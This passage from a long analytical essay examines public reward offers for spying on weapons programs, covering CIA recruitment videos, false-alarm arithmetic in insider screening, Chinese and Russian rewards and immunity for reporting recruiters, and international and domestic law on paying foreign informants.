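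Ridicule is a sensible response whether or not the videos work, because sounding alarmed would encourage more of them. So the replies aren't evidence of how much these states have spent on looking for informants.

Hu Xijin, a commentator for the Chinese state-funded newspaper Global Times, argued that the 2025 videos were never meant to recruit anyone. Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (2025) quotes him as saying the CIA wanted to "muddy the waters". If China caught someone who had responded, that person would go to prison and Chinese counterintelligence would have used resources on the case, while the CIA lost nothing. If nobody responded, the videos could still make Chinese officials suspect one another.

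Russia's ambassador in Washington made a similar complaint in 2022 about FBI advertisements aimed at phones near his embassy. He called them an attempt to "sow confusion" among his staff, according to Alaska Native News. The FBI would not say whether it had identified any spies through the advertisements.

American officials describe their aim as recruitment. One involved in the 2023 Russian video said it was "absolutely not" meant to stir up unrest among the population, according to Euromaidan Press' *CIA hopes to recruit Russian spies through channel on Telegram*. That denial leaves open whether the CIA also hoped to make officials distrust each other. Its careful contact instructions suggest that it wants replies, but it may well welcome the distrust too.

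Hu was wrong that the United States has nothing to lose. Desmond Shum, who wrote a memoir about corruption in the Chinese Communist Party, thought the videos could disrupt trade talks because Beijing would see them as an attack on the party's control. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, caused a similar dispute in September 2026 when, according to Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), he said that information held by Chinese companies working on AI, semiconductors and biotechnology could count as intelligence. China called the CIA a "bandit", and CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) noted that the two countries' leaders were due to meet. His remarks also gave Chinese security officials a reason to watch the staff of private AI companies more closely.

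### Screening 10,000 people

Suppose a missile program employs 10,000 people, and five of them are informing for a rival. The security service gives everyone a test that catches four of the five informants and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other employees.

The test flags about 200 of the 9,995 innocent employees, so the service has to investigate about 204 people to find four informants, and it still misses one. As with tips from the public, most alarms are false because real cases are rare.

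| Situation | Informants flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are informants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five informants | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| No informants | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| Five informants, and a stricter test that catches two and wrongly flags 0.2 percent | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Five informants, and a second, independent test of the same quality | 3.2 | 4 | 44% |

The program would investigate 200 innocent people even if nobody had answered the rival's offer. It also could not tell from the total whether it had any informants, because the number of false alarms would typically vary by chance by about 14 in either direction, which is more than the four real informants add.

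If each investigation occupies two officers for three months, 200 investigations take 100 officer-years. If the test were repeated every year and its errors were random, it would wrongly flag about 960 different people over five years, nearly a tenth of the staff.

A second test would clear most of the innocent people flagged by the first, unless it flagged the same nervous people again. Real lie detectors also probably have a higher error rate than the 2 percent assumed here.

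Suspicion of a spy has caused similar disruption inside the CIA. In the 1960s a Soviet defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, persuaded the agency's counterintelligence chief, James Angleton, that the KGB had a spy in the CIA. The search damaged the careers of several loyal officers and never found the spy Golitsyn had described. Congress later allowed the agency to compensate some of these officers. Golitsyn seems to have believed what he said, so the KGB may have benefited from disruption it did not plan.

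### A slower program or a more secret one

Suspicion can slow a weapons program, particularly if few people have the necessary skills. If only three engineers at a rocket plant understand how to cast solid fuel and the security service suspends one for six months, production may suffer. Engineers who can't discuss their work with other teams will also repeat mistakes those teams have already corrected.

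It is hard to measure how much a reward offer adds to distrust within a weapons program. Closed programs already watch their staff, and some governments already suspect their officials for other reasons. Cohen notes that more than 20 senior Chinese military officials have lost their posts or come under investigation since 2023. These removals and investigations began before the CIA released its first Mandarin video. The videos exploit that distrust, but there is no public evidence that they have increased it. China and Russia also pay citizens who report recruiters, so people outside the security services do some of the surveillance.

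The extra surveillance can also deter the people the rewards are meant to recruit. In the earlier example, the engineer valued the chance to inform at $350,000 and put her expected loss at $500,000, based on a 10 percent chance of getting caught. If the rival's advertising leads the plant to watch its staff more closely, raising her risk to 15 percent, her expected loss becomes $750,000. The rival would then have to more than double what it offers her in money, safety and satisfaction before she would talk.

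Even if she did, she might have less to tell. A security service worried about informants would try to keep installers from hearing managers discuss why they had not declared the plant. If it succeeded, she could still report the plant's location but could not provide evidence that the managers had deliberately left it undeclared.

Screening would probably also remove the people most likely to report a breach of the missile agreement. A security service looking for disloyalty is likely to suspect employees who speak foreign languages, have relatives abroad, or have dealt with international inspectors. It would certainly notice a manager who had argued for declaring the plant. Someone who hid his views as carefully as No Kum-sok did might pass every test, but a state can't count on having such a person in the right factory.

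These losses mattered little in 1953 because the United States was at war, wanted the MiGs out of the sky, and didn't need North Korean pilots to report on anything. Under an arms agreement, slowing the other side's program is worth less if the program was already within the limits, and losing honest insiders does more harm than it did in 1953.

An offer can also make an innocent government look guilty. Suppose the engineer's government had declared every missile factory, but the rival's offer frightened it into closing sites to visitors and forbidding staff to speak to inspectors. A government hiding a factory would do the same, so the rival could mistake precautions prompted by its own offer for evidence of cheating.

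## Rewards in China and Russia for reporting foreign recruitment

A state can counter a rival's reward by promising its own citizens money or immunity from prosecution if they report foreign recruitment attempts. China publishes the amounts it will pay, while Russia mainly promises immunity.

A government's reward can persuade people to report foreign recruiters they would otherwise have ignored, even if it is smaller than the foreign offer. The engineer who knew about the hidden rocket plant at first expected to lose more by informing on it than she would gain, so she kept quiet and earned nothing. If her own government pays even $1,000 for reporting a recruiter, she earns more than she would by keeping quiet, and she runs little risk.

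### China's scale of payments

On 10 April 2017, Beijing's state security bureau began offering 10,000 to 500,000 yuan for successful reports of spying, according to Global Times' *Beijing government to give cash rewards to people who spot spies* (2017). The maximum was nearly six times the city's average annual wage, which Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing offers big bucks for spy tip-off* put at 85,000 yuan in 2015. The bureau received nearly 5,000 tips in the first year, according to China Daily's *Cash rewards help combat espionage* (2018). The informants it paid included scientific researchers and cab drivers, according to KTVZ's *China offers $15,000 cash — or a ‘spiritual reward’ — for national security tip-offs*.

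In June 2022, China's Ministry of State Security issued national rules on these rewards. *中国の改正「反スパイ法」に関する補足（その 2）* (2023), a guide to Chinese counterespionage law by the Japanese trade-security center CISTEC, translates them in full. To qualify for a reward, a report must identify a suspect or give specific evidence of an act that endangers national security. The information must be new to the authorities or more detailed than what they already have. It must also prove true and help them prevent, stop or punish the act.

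| Grade | Beijing's 2017 scale | National rules since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100,000 to 500,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) or more |
| Second | 50,000 to 100,000 yuan | 30,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Third | 10,000 to 50,000 yuan | 10,000 to 30,000 yuan |
| Fourth | None | Up to 10,000 yuan |

The China Project reports the two higher grades of reward in Beijing, and the lowest can be inferred from the 10,000 yuan minimum. The national rules set no maximum, but they let officials award a certificate instead of cash.

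In some ways these terms are better for informants than those of Rewards for Justice. Officials must start the reward procedure within 30 working days of dealing with the case, and tell the informant within 10 working days of deciding. An official who withholds a reward without good reason can face discipline. The rules provide no appeal, however.

People can report anonymously, but to be paid they must supply something that identifies them as the source. Informants and their close relatives can ask for protection. Foreigners can also claim rewards. If several people separately report the same thing, only the first is eligible, which gives a suspicious colleague a reason to report a suspicion before checking it.

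Under the rules, people who invent a story to frame someone, defraud the program or disrupt its work lose any reward and may face prosecution, but there is no penalty for an honest mistake.

Because information must be new to earn a reward, reports of personal approaches are more likely to qualify. A scientist can't earn a reward by reporting one of the CIA's recruitment videos, because the ministry has seen it too. But if a stranger at a conference offers him money, he may be the only person who can identify the stranger.

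On 1 November 2026 the ministry said it had rewarded more than 800 people since 2019 through nationwide awards, according to Global Times' *More than 800 people honored for reporting activities endangering national security* (2026). That is about 100 people a year nationwide, while Beijing alone received nearly 5,000 tips in one year. Local bureaus may have rewarded others. The ministry has not published the total paid or the number of tips that proved false, so outsiders can't judge how accurate the tips are.

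The payment grades appear unchanged. The main legal change since 2022 was a revised Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect in July 2023. It mentions rewards for reporting espionage and requires anyone who discovers espionage to report it promptly.

### Chinese scientists who received foreign offers

A doctoral student named Li was among the informants rewarded in the first year of Beijing's reward scheme. He met a man called Peter at an academic workshop, who said he was a researcher at an international institute. They discussed academic questions by email, and Peter sent papers and small gifts. Peter then offered to help Li get permanent residence in the United States in exchange for information about a classified program. Li broke off contact and reported him. China Daily does not give the size of the reward.

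A scientist named Zhang took longer to become suspicious. As a postdoctoral researcher abroad, he accepted paid consulting work from a man who claimed to manage projects for an investment firm. The questions gradually moved from academic topics to classified projects, and Zhang disclosed some internal information from his doctoral research. After he joined a Chinese defense institute, his contacts asked about the core components of a piece of equipment. He stopped cooperating and later told his employer about them during a routine interview.

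The authorities did not prosecute Zhang. Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution after voluntarily reporting foreign spy recruitment* (2026) lists the ministry's reasons: he had come forward voluntarily, had not known who the men were while he was abroad, had cut contact, and had done no serious harm. The Counter-Espionage Law permits such leniency but does not guarantee it, so a scientist who had revealed something more damaging could not count on it.

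Other people accepted such offers and were punished. An unemployed man named Wang photographed border sites and military installations for 500 yuan (about $70) per assignment, according to Global Times' *China's MSS exposes foreign espionage cases involving online romance, job offers* (2026). In another case, which CISTEC also translated, an employee of a foreign metals firm offered money to a deputy general manager at a rare-earths company for details of China's stockpiling plans, which the manager knew were state secrets.

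The ministry chose these cases and published them as warnings. It gave only surnames and did not identify the foreign services, so outsiders cannot check the details. The cases are better evidence of how the ministry wants citizens to respond than of how citizens usually respond.

### Russia's release from liability

Russian law can exempt a person who has already agreed to help a foreign service from criminal liability for treason, which is worth more to them than cash. Treason under Article 275 of the Criminal Code carries 12 to 20 years in prison or, as an official explainer from the Kostroma region confirms, life. Under a note to the article, the exemption applies if the offender voluntarily tells the authorities in time, or otherwise helps prevent further damage to Russia's interests, and has committed no other crime.

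In July 2022, Государственная Дума's *Федеральный закон от 14.07.2022 № 260-ФЗ* (2022) added Article 275.1, which punishes a Russian citizen who has not committed treason but establishes and maintains confidential cooperation with a foreign state or organization in order to help it act against Russia's security. The penalty is three to eight years in prison. The article has its own exemption from liability, but only for someone who reports the relationship voluntarily and in time and has done nothing to carry out a task.

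The less serious offense therefore has stricter conditions for avoiding punishment. A scientist who hands over a secret file and then confesses might avoid punishment under Article 275 by helping to limit the damage, but one who completes a trial assignment too minor to count as treason would not qualify under Article 275.1. Neither note defines "in time", so investigators and courts have broad discretion to decide who has waited too long.

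Russia does not appear to have a published cash reward specifically for reporting a foreign recruiter. A 1995 law on police and security operations allows agencies to pay people who help them solve crimes, so the FSB could pay an informant case by case. A scientist in Russia can't look up the reward amount, as one in China could.

The FSB has offered a different financial incentive. In past years, its website invited Russians already working for foreign intelligence to call a hotline and become double agents. It promised to keep their names confidential and let them keep all the money they received from the foreign service. It is unclear whether the invitation still stands. When an FSB officer urged people to report Ukrainian recruiters in August 2026, the state news service Vesti quoted the officer on release from liability but did not mention money.

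If the promise still applies, it could be valuable, because courts can confiscate money earned through treason and, since the 2022 law, through confidential cooperation. But the promise is not in the Criminal Code, so a double agent would have to trust the FSB to honor it.

### A scientist's four choices

Suppose a man who works for a foreign intelligence service offers a rocket-fuel chemist $50,000 for a summary of classified test results. The chemist can accept, ignore him, report him, or pretend to accept.

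| Choice | In China | In Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Espionage, once he knowingly takes a task from a foreign spy service | Treason if he passes state secrets, or possibly confidential cooperation if he only agrees |
| Ignore | May breach the duty to report espionage | Safer than accepting, but suspicious if the FSB learns of the offer |
| Report | Possible cash or a certificate | No standard payment |
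| Pretend to accept, without official approval | Can look the same as accepting | Can look the same as accepting, and any task he carries out rules out release under Article 275.1 |

The Chinese rewards probably affect someone who wants to accept a recruiter's offer mainly through his colleagues. A chemist who expects $50,000 for the summary might not be tempted by $15,000 for reporting the recruiter. But the reward gives his colleagues a reason to watch him, which raises his chance of getting caught.

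Ignoring a recruiter's offer is riskier for a chemist if the recruiter has also approached other chemists. If one of them reports him, investigators may ask why the others did not. Each chemist therefore has a reason to report him, even one who dislikes his government and wishes the recruiter no harm.

Reporting carries some risk, because the security service may examine everything else the chemist has discussed with foreigners. The risk is larger if he has already taken money. Release from liability matters most in that case, because without it he might decide he has nothing to lose by continuing.

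Pretending to accept recruitment on his own initiative would be a bad idea for the chemist. China's Counter-Espionage Law defines espionage to include accepting a task from a spy organization, with no exception in that definition for people who plan to expose the recruiter later. In Russia, he could lose the protection of Article 275.1 by sending even harmless information as bait. In either country, he would be much safer reporting the approach first and continuing contact only if the security service asked him to.

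Even with official approval, the job would be long and dangerous. He would have to lie convincingly to professionals and might be unable to stop when he wanted to.

### The risk to the foreign payer

A foreign service that approaches the chemist can't easily tell whether an acceptance is sincere. Suppose it approaches 100 scientists, and ten would accept sincerely if there were no counter-offer. The counter-offer deters five of those ten and leads 20 other scientists to report the approach. The security service asks five of those 20 to play along. The foreign service still appears to have ten agents, so it can't tell from the total that half of them now work against it.

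A double agent can give false information to the foreign service that pays him, and can also reveal how it communicates and whom it sends to meetings. An offer like the FSB's adds another problem, because an agent who began sincerely can change sides years later and keep the money.

In 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer who had defected, told the CIA that nearly all the Cubans it had recruited were working for the Cuban government.

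The security service may learn of some contacts before anyone makes an offer. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, Välisluureamet, warns in *FSB counterintelligence and collaboration with Russian research institutions* that the FSB tries to recruit Russian academics who meet with foreign embassies, and is therefore likely to learn about those contacts.

A public reward offer protects the payer's officers better than a personal approach does, because an informant who uses Tor never meets one.

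### The security case and its costs

Both governments say they are responding to real recruitment. China's ministry attributed the 2022 rules to growing threats from foreign intelligence agencies, according to Malay Mail's *China encourages public to help with national security with cash for tip-offs* (2022). The CIA's videos give that claim some support. The Insider's *Not-so-secret services* describes leaked FSB documents that report more foreign approaches to people with access to state secrets since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, often during business trips and increasingly online. The documents were classified, so they are better evidence of the FSB's concerns than its public warnings are. In June 2026, RIA Novosti also carried an FSB warning that Ukrainian services were using Telegram to recruit young Russians for attacks on military commanders.

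China's rewards also cover much more than recruitment. The city of Putian paid its first cash reward, 10,000 yuan, to a university student who reported unspecified "reactionary speech" online, according to Sixth Tone. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that the ministry used its website to invite tips about attempts to "overthrow the socialist system" and about foreigners meeting anyone strongly suspected of endangering state security, which could include dissidents.

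Commentators in RFA's *China* (2017) warned that Beijing's rewards put foreign journalists and charity workers at risk of detention. In August 2023, the US State Department expressed concern about the ministry's appeal for public help. According to CISTEC, the ministry replied that many countries have similar laws and that businesses operating legally in China had nothing to fear.

An honest informant could still easily make a mistake. Until Peter asked about the classified program, he did what ordinary academic collaborators do. The ministry has also warned that photographs of rivets and panel seams at air shows can reveal how well a country makes stealth aircraft, according to Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026). The warning may be accurate, but it gives people a reason to suspect any aviation enthusiast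 with a good camera. The reward rules provide no compensation for people who are wrongly reported.

A wrongly accused Russian is unlikely to be acquitted. Team 29 (2018), a group of Russian lawyers, found that fewer than 1 percent of Russian criminal cases end in acquittal or exoneration, and that defendants have confessed in over 90 percent of the cases that reach court. Those figures cover all crimes. Treason trials usually take place in secret, which makes errors harder to discover.

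Russian scientists also face prosecution for work they thought was public. Anatoly Maslov, an aerodynamics specialist in Novosibirsk, was sentenced to 14 years for treason in 2024. Colleagues had written in an open letter that their institute's experts repeatedly checked the scientists' papers and presentations and found nothing secret. His case would give any Russian scientist a reason to avoid foreign colleagues, although it did not depend on a reward.

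In November 2026, the FSB expanded its list of unclassified military information that it considers dangerous in foreign hands, according to Vesti. The additions include data on convicts who sign military contracts.

These laws could also apply to someone who reports a treaty violation to a neutral inspectorate. Russia's Articles 275 and 275.1 cover international organizations as well as foreign states, and China's definition of espionage includes illegally giving state secrets to any organization abroad. If the engineer lived in China and secretly told inspectors about the undeclared rocket plant, a colleague who found out could apply for a reward for reporting her.

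## What international law says about inducing foreigners to disclose state secrets

Markus Reichel, an employee of the BND, the German service that had handled Curveball, passed secret documents to the CIA from 2008 to 2014. *The Riddle of the Sands*, a legal study of peacetime spying (Terry, 2020), reports that the CIA allegedly paid him about 90,000 euros. A German court sentenced Reichel to eight years in prison for treason. Germany told the CIA's senior officer in Berlin to leave, and Chancellor Angela Merkel called American spying unacceptable. No CIA officer appears to have stood trial for paying him.

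The case raises four separate legal questions: whether the United States breached international law by paying Reichel, whether its officers committed a crime under German law, whether Reichel did, and whether any other state had to protect him. The answers can differ. For example, international law might allow a state to invite a disclosure even if the informant's own country can imprison her for it.

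### Whether peacetime espionage is lawful

No treaty generally permits or prohibits spying in peacetime, and no international court has settled the matter. Iran suggested that American spying might justify the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. As Terry notes, the International Court of Justice found that Iran had not substantiated the accusation, and that spying would not have excused taking hostages anyway.

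Lawyers who consider espionage lawful usually start with the Lotus case. In 1926 the French steamer Lotus struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer for manslaughter. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice disagreed, holding that Turkey could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The court wrote in its judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces, that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. These lawyers reason that spying is therefore lawful, because states have never agreed to prohibit it.

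The next paragraph of the judgment supports the opposite view. It bars a state from exercising power "in any form" on foreign soil unless some rule allows it. Lawyers who consider espionage unlawful argue that a spy abroad exercises such power. In 1960, soon after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, US Secretary of State Christian Herter told senators that all forms of espionage violate sovereignty.

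Some defenders of spying reply that custom has created an exception. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Navarrete and Buchan (2019), in *Out of the Legal Wilderness*, concede that spying is widespread but argue that secret acts can't count toward custom. They also argue that states have avoided defending their spying in legal terms. Terry writes that no state accused of espionage has ever claimed its conduct was legal.

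Public reward offers are better evidence of a custom than secret spying, because anyone can read them. But few states publish offers aimed at a rival's secrets. The State Department justified its November 2026 offer on Iran's nuclear program by citing Iran's failure to meet its obligations to the IAEA, and does not appear to have claimed a general right to buy other governments' secrets. Iran protested at once. A few offers are not enough to establish a custom, particularly when the targeted states object.

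Arms treaties don't settle the question either. Some protect national technical means, such as satellites, but do not mention paid informants. Others allow foreign inspectors into a country, and Terry argues that states would not need to grant such rights if spying were already lawful. That argument is persuasive for inspectors who cross a border, but less so for a government that invites foreigners to volunteer information and sends no one abroad.

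After reunification, German courts had to decide whether to punish East German spies. The Constitutional Court called espionage "legally ambivalent", because international law did not prohibit it but let states prosecute spies. The Federal Court of Justice inferred that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit.

Many lawyers now assess the legality of each method of spying separately. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 guide by an international group of experts on how existing law applies to cyber operations, takes this approach. Its Rule 32, quoted in CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, holds that cyber espionage "does not per se violate international law" but that the method used might. Navarrete and Buchan apply the same test to other kinds of spying, as does Terry, who concludes that most methods violate international law. This approach suits rewards best, because advertising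 a reward on a web page raises different legal problems from handing over cash in a foreign capital.

*The Liberty to Spy* proposes a test based on purpose. It accepts spying that serves national security or international stability, and treats spying to commit an internationally wrongful act, or to benefit companies, as unlawful. Under this test, a rival could lawfully pay for the location of the engineer's hidden rocket plant to check compliance with the missile agreement, but not to prepare an illegal air strike. The distinction is morally reasonable but hard to apply, because the same coordinates serve both purposes and the payer may not have decided between them.

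### Where the payer acts

A state can breach another's territorial sovereignty without doing any damage. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (Terry, 2024) gives the example of an unauthorized flight through a country's airspace. American officials relied on the same rule in 2023, when they called a Chinese surveillance balloon over the United States a clear violation of sovereignty.

An intelligence officer who enters the engineer's country and pays her there therefore probably breaches that country's sovereignty. In 2008 a Canadian federal court refused Canada's intelligence service a warrant for operations abroad, partly because intrusive investigations would infringe the sovereignty of the countries concerned.

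In a 2020 study, Terry extends this argument to the bribery of officials in general, arguing that the payer exercises its own power through the person it bribes. Christoph Gusy, a German legal scholar, disagrees because he thinks spying rarely stops a government from governing. Terry answers that the Lotus judgment bars the exercise of power "in any form", whether or not it obstructs anyone. The rule on overflight supports Terry's answer, at least when the payer's officer is physically present.

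The argument is weaker when an informant answers an advertisement. Terry relies on the payer's effective control over the operation, which is a demanding test. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found too little evidence to attribute the acts of the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, to the United States, even though it had trained, armed and equipped them. A state that publishes a reward has much less control over the informant, who decides whether to reply and what to photograph. The case for control becomes stronger if an intelligence officer later tells the informant which files to copy.

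Online offers also reach across borders, and states disagree about how sovereignty applies to computers. In 2024 the African Union, which has 55 members, declared that a state acts unlawfully whenever it gains unauthorized access to computer infrastructure in another state's territory, even if the access does no harm. Just Security's *Austria’s Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* reports that Austria, China and Costa Rica also think cyber espionage can be unlawful, while Canada, New Zealand and the United States argue that international law does not regulate pure espionage. The United Kingdom treats sovereignty in cyberspace as a principle rather than an enforceable rule. Terry says this position has little support.

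An online reward offer is probably lawful even under the African Union's rule, because anyone who opens a web page has agreed to receive it. That would change if an engineer sent a rival state her password and it used the password to enter her plant's servers, because her consent would not count as her government's.

The offer is harder to defend legally when a diplomat makes it. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 requires diplomats to respect local law and to gather information only by lawful means. In 1985 Liberia expelled the entire Soviet mission for spying that it called "gross interference", according to Navarrete and Buchan. CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, a worked example about a diplomat who steals data, concludes that the diplomat's operations most likely broke local criminal law and might also have breached the convention.

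Rewards for Justice invites informants to visit American embassies, which complicates this rule. If an Iranian traveler walks into the US embassy in Turkey and describes an Iranian factory, the embassy has obtained no Turkish secret, though Turkey could still object to its territory being used that way. If a Turkish official walked in with Turkish missile plans, the United States would find it much harder to argue that it had obtained them by lawful means.

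| How the payer reaches the engineer | Main legal objection | Strength | What its officials risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online offer from abroad | It encourages her to break her country's law | Weak | Charges, and arrest if they travel |
| Approach by a diplomat posted in her country | It breaches diplomatic law | Strong | Expulsion, but not trial while immunity lasts |
| Cash from an undercover officer in her country | It breaches territorial sovereignty | Strong | Arrest and prison |
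| Meeting in a third country | It breaches the third country's sovereignty | Moderate | Arrest there, if local law covers it |

Officials can break the target state's criminal law even if their government has complied with international law. CCDCOE notes that domestic law usually prohibits spying, even where international law may not. The Lotus judgment allows a state to treat a crime committed abroad as committed on its territory if the effects occur there. The engineer's government could therefore charge the official who wrote the advertisement in the rival's capital. It could not send police there to arrest him, so the charge would matter mainly when he traveled.

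Diplomats have immunity from prosecution, although their government remains responsible for what they do. Other officials may claim immunity for acts they performed for their state, but this gives them little protection, since governments regularly imprison foreign intelligence officers they catch.

### Whether a reward is an unlawful intervention

A target state can also argue that a bounty interferes in its affairs. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) bars states from intervening, directly or indirectly, in one another's internal or external affairs. It also forbids measures that coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights. The declaration is not a treaty, but in the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice used it as evidence of a customary rule that binds all states.

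The court defined the rule more narrowly than the declaration's wording might suggest. An intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion and concerns a matter that the target state may decide freely. To condemn a reward offer on this ground, the target would therefore have to show that the offer interferes in its affairs, that the matter is one the target may decide freely, and that the offer is coercive.

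A state plainly interferes in how another government runs its weapons program when it offers rewards for the names of scientists and the location of equipment, and pays that government's employees to disobey orders.

The target state may decide the matter freely unless it has accepted limits on it. When the United States complained that Nicaragua was building up its armed forces excessively, the International Court of Justice answered that no rule limits a state's armaments except rules the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise". Without the missile agreement, the engineer's government could build as many rocket plants as it liked. Under the agreement, it may not exceed the limit or leave a factory off its list, but it may still decide matters the agreement does not cover, such as the design of its rocket motors.

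A UN Security Council resolution can also limit what a state may freely decide, because UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. In 2006 the Council ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and suspend its ballistic missile activities, so North Korea can't claim a free choice about either. Britain, France and Germany hold that earlier Council resolutions restricting Iran's enrichment came back into force in September 2025, but Iran, Russia and China reject this. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran has accepted a duty not to acquire nuclear weapons, but the treaty also recognizes its right to peaceful nuclear energy. A reward offer that covers all of Iran's nuclear facilities therefore concerns some matters that Iran may decide freely, along with others that it may not.

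When a state gives up its free choice by accepting an obligation, not every other state gains the right to police that obligation. The United States had also accused Nicaragua of breaking promises to the Organization of American States. The International Court of Justice found no binding promise, but added that even if there had been one, only the organization could have monitored it. This helps Iran argue that monitoring its safeguards obligations is a matter for the IAEA. The ruling gives that argument limited support, because the court was rejecting an American claim to enforce the promises by means that included armed force, and a request for information is much milder. The rival state in the engineer's case is also in a better position than the United States was, because her government made its promises under the missile agreement directly to that state.

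Coercion is the hardest element of unlawful intervention to show. Austria's definition, quoted by Just Security, requires an attempt by one state to compel another to change its behavior involuntarily. Paying an engineer to report a weapons plant gives her another option, and her government can still keep the plant open. Losing the secret harms her government, but the rival state has not forced it to adopt a policy.

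A bounty is a form of pressure if a government publishes it to make the program so hard to run that the target state gives in, or promises to withdraw it once the target admits inspectors. But pressing a state to allow inspections it is already obliged to accept is different from pressing it to change its political system. Threatening to publish stolen secrets unless the target signed a new treaty would be a much clearer case of coercion.

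Rewards for something other than information also need separate treatment. *Pragmatism and Principle*, an article on intelligence agencies, argues that an act that would be unlawful if a state did it openly is still unlawful when done secretly. If the rival paid the engineer to wreck the casting equipment, it could not defend the sabotage by calling it espionage.

A rival whose payment did break international law might claim that it was a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful response intended to make another state stop its own breach. The rival would then have to show that the engineer's government had broken the missile agreement, but it is paying her because it doesn't yet know whether that happened. According to Just Security, Austria holds that states can't justify cyber measures as countermeasures before a wrongful act has occurred. By the same reasoning, a state couldn't justify a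 payment made on suspicion as a countermeasure if there turned out to have been no breach.

The ICJ has also rejected a right to enter another state's territory without consent to collect evidence. In 1946 the British navy swept mines from Albanian waters after explosions had damaged two of its ships, and Britain said it had needed the mines as evidence. The court rejected this argument in 1949, in a judgment later quoted in the Nicaragua case, because such a right would in practice belong to "the most powerful States". The same concern applies to bounties, since few governments can offer $20 million and a new home. But Britain had sent warships into Albanian waters, so the ruling is a better precedent against secret entry than against advertising a reward.

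### Rewards in wartime

The rules change when states are at war, as the United States and Iran have been in 2026. The Hague Regulations of 1907 expressly permit measures needed to obtain information about the enemy. They and the later Geneva Conventions prohibit a belligerent from compelling enemy nationals to fight their own country, or using physical or moral coercion to get information from civilians under its control. Neither rule prohibits paying a volunteer, which suggests that the drafters were more concerned about coercion than inducement.

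The Hague Regulations define a spy as someone who gathers information secretly or under false pretenses in a zone of military operations, intending to pass it to the enemy. A soldier who scouts in uniform is not a spy. Captors may punish a spy, but only after a trial. If a spy from the armed forces rejoins them and is captured later, the enemy must treat him as a prisoner of war and can't punish him for the earlier spying.

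These rules mainly concern people in the hands of an enemy, so they would do little to help the engineer if her own government tried her for treason.

Wartime law treats a reward for killing more strictly than a reward for information. The Hague Regulations prohibit treacherously killing or wounding members of the enemy's nation or army. The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare interpreted this as a ban on putting a price on an enemy's head or offering a reward for him "dead or alive". The manual still allowed soldiers to attack individual enemy officers.

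In wartime, a state can probably lawfully offer Iranians a reward for a general's whereabouts, but probably not for killing him. A reward for his whereabouts is probably lawful even if the tip leads to an air strike, provided that the strike itself is lawful. The former American offer for Osama bin Laden's "capture or death" came close to a reward for killing, although it also covered information.

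On the more common view, research alone does not make a civilian weapons scientist a lawful target, even if the laboratory is one. If a government paid for such a scientist's home address and then bombed the home to kill him, the payment would not make the attack lawful, and the person who sent the address would have helped to kill a protected civilian.

### The informant's guilt under her own law

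The engineer's own country decides whether she has committed a crime. If she were charged with treason, the lawfulness of the rival's offer would be no defense, and her government's breach of the missile agreement might not be a defense either. Helping a friendly country's intelligence service can also be risky. Switzerland investigated the Tinners for helping the CIA.

In 1929 the German magazine *Die Weltbühne* published an article about the country's secret military aviation, which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. In 1931 Germany's highest court convicted the author, Walter Kreiser, and the editor, Carl von Ossietzky, of betraying military secrets, and sentenced each to 18 months in prison. Ossietzky later won the Nobel Peace Prize, but in 1992 the Federal Court of Justice declined to reopen his case.

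German law has since changed. Under section 93 of the Criminal Code, a fact is not a state secret if it breaches an international arms limit and Germany has hidden it from its treaty partners. This exception might well have protected Ossietzky. But section 97a still punishes someone who gives such a fact to a foreign power, if doing so risks serious harm to Germany's external security. If the engineer were German, she might be free to tell a newspaper about the undeclared plant but go to prison for telling the rival. It is less clear how a German court would treat a report to the treaty's inspectors.

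### Free expression and the Tshwane Principles

Human rights law protects the right to share information but allows governments to restrict it when necessary for national security. In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), an air force officer had received a five-month suspended sentence for giving a private company a technical study on guided missiles. The European Court of Human Rights found no breach of his freedom of expression, reasoning that even an indication of how far a weapon had progressed could seriously damage national security.

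The same court has protected some officials who exposed wrongdoing. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), a prosecutor's office had dismissed its press officer for leaking letters that suggested political interference. The court ruled in his favor after weighing the public interest, the harm, his motives and whether he could have reported the matter another way. It also said that someone who acts expecting money deserves less protection. A $20 million reward could therefore weaken the engineer's defense, even if she would have disclosed the plant without payment.

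The Tshwane Principles, by contrast, would protect public employees who reasonably believe they are revealing certain kinds of wrongdoing, whatever their motives, unless they know the information is false. Employees would usually have to try internal or independent oversight bodies before going public, unless those bodies were ineffective or the danger was urgent. Civil society organizations and academic centers completed the principles in 2013, after consulting more than 500 experts, to guide governments on secrecy and national security.

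The engineer would still have trouble relying on the principles. Their list of wrongdoing includes crimes, corruption and dangers to public safety, but not the breach of an arms treaty as such. They also allow governments to keep the production and capabilities of weapons secret. They make an important exception for weapons of mass destruction, treating a state's possession or acquisition of them as a matter of overriding public interest, though not necessarily the details of how they work. A chemist who revealed a secret nerve-agent plant would have a much better claim than an engineer who revealed a secret plant for conventional rockets.

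Even the chemist might lose that protection by selling the information to a rival, because the principles are written for disclosures to oversight bodies and the public. They are also not legally binding. A court could use them to interpret its own country's law, but the states that punish informants most severely are unlikely to allow this.

### Asylum and protection from return

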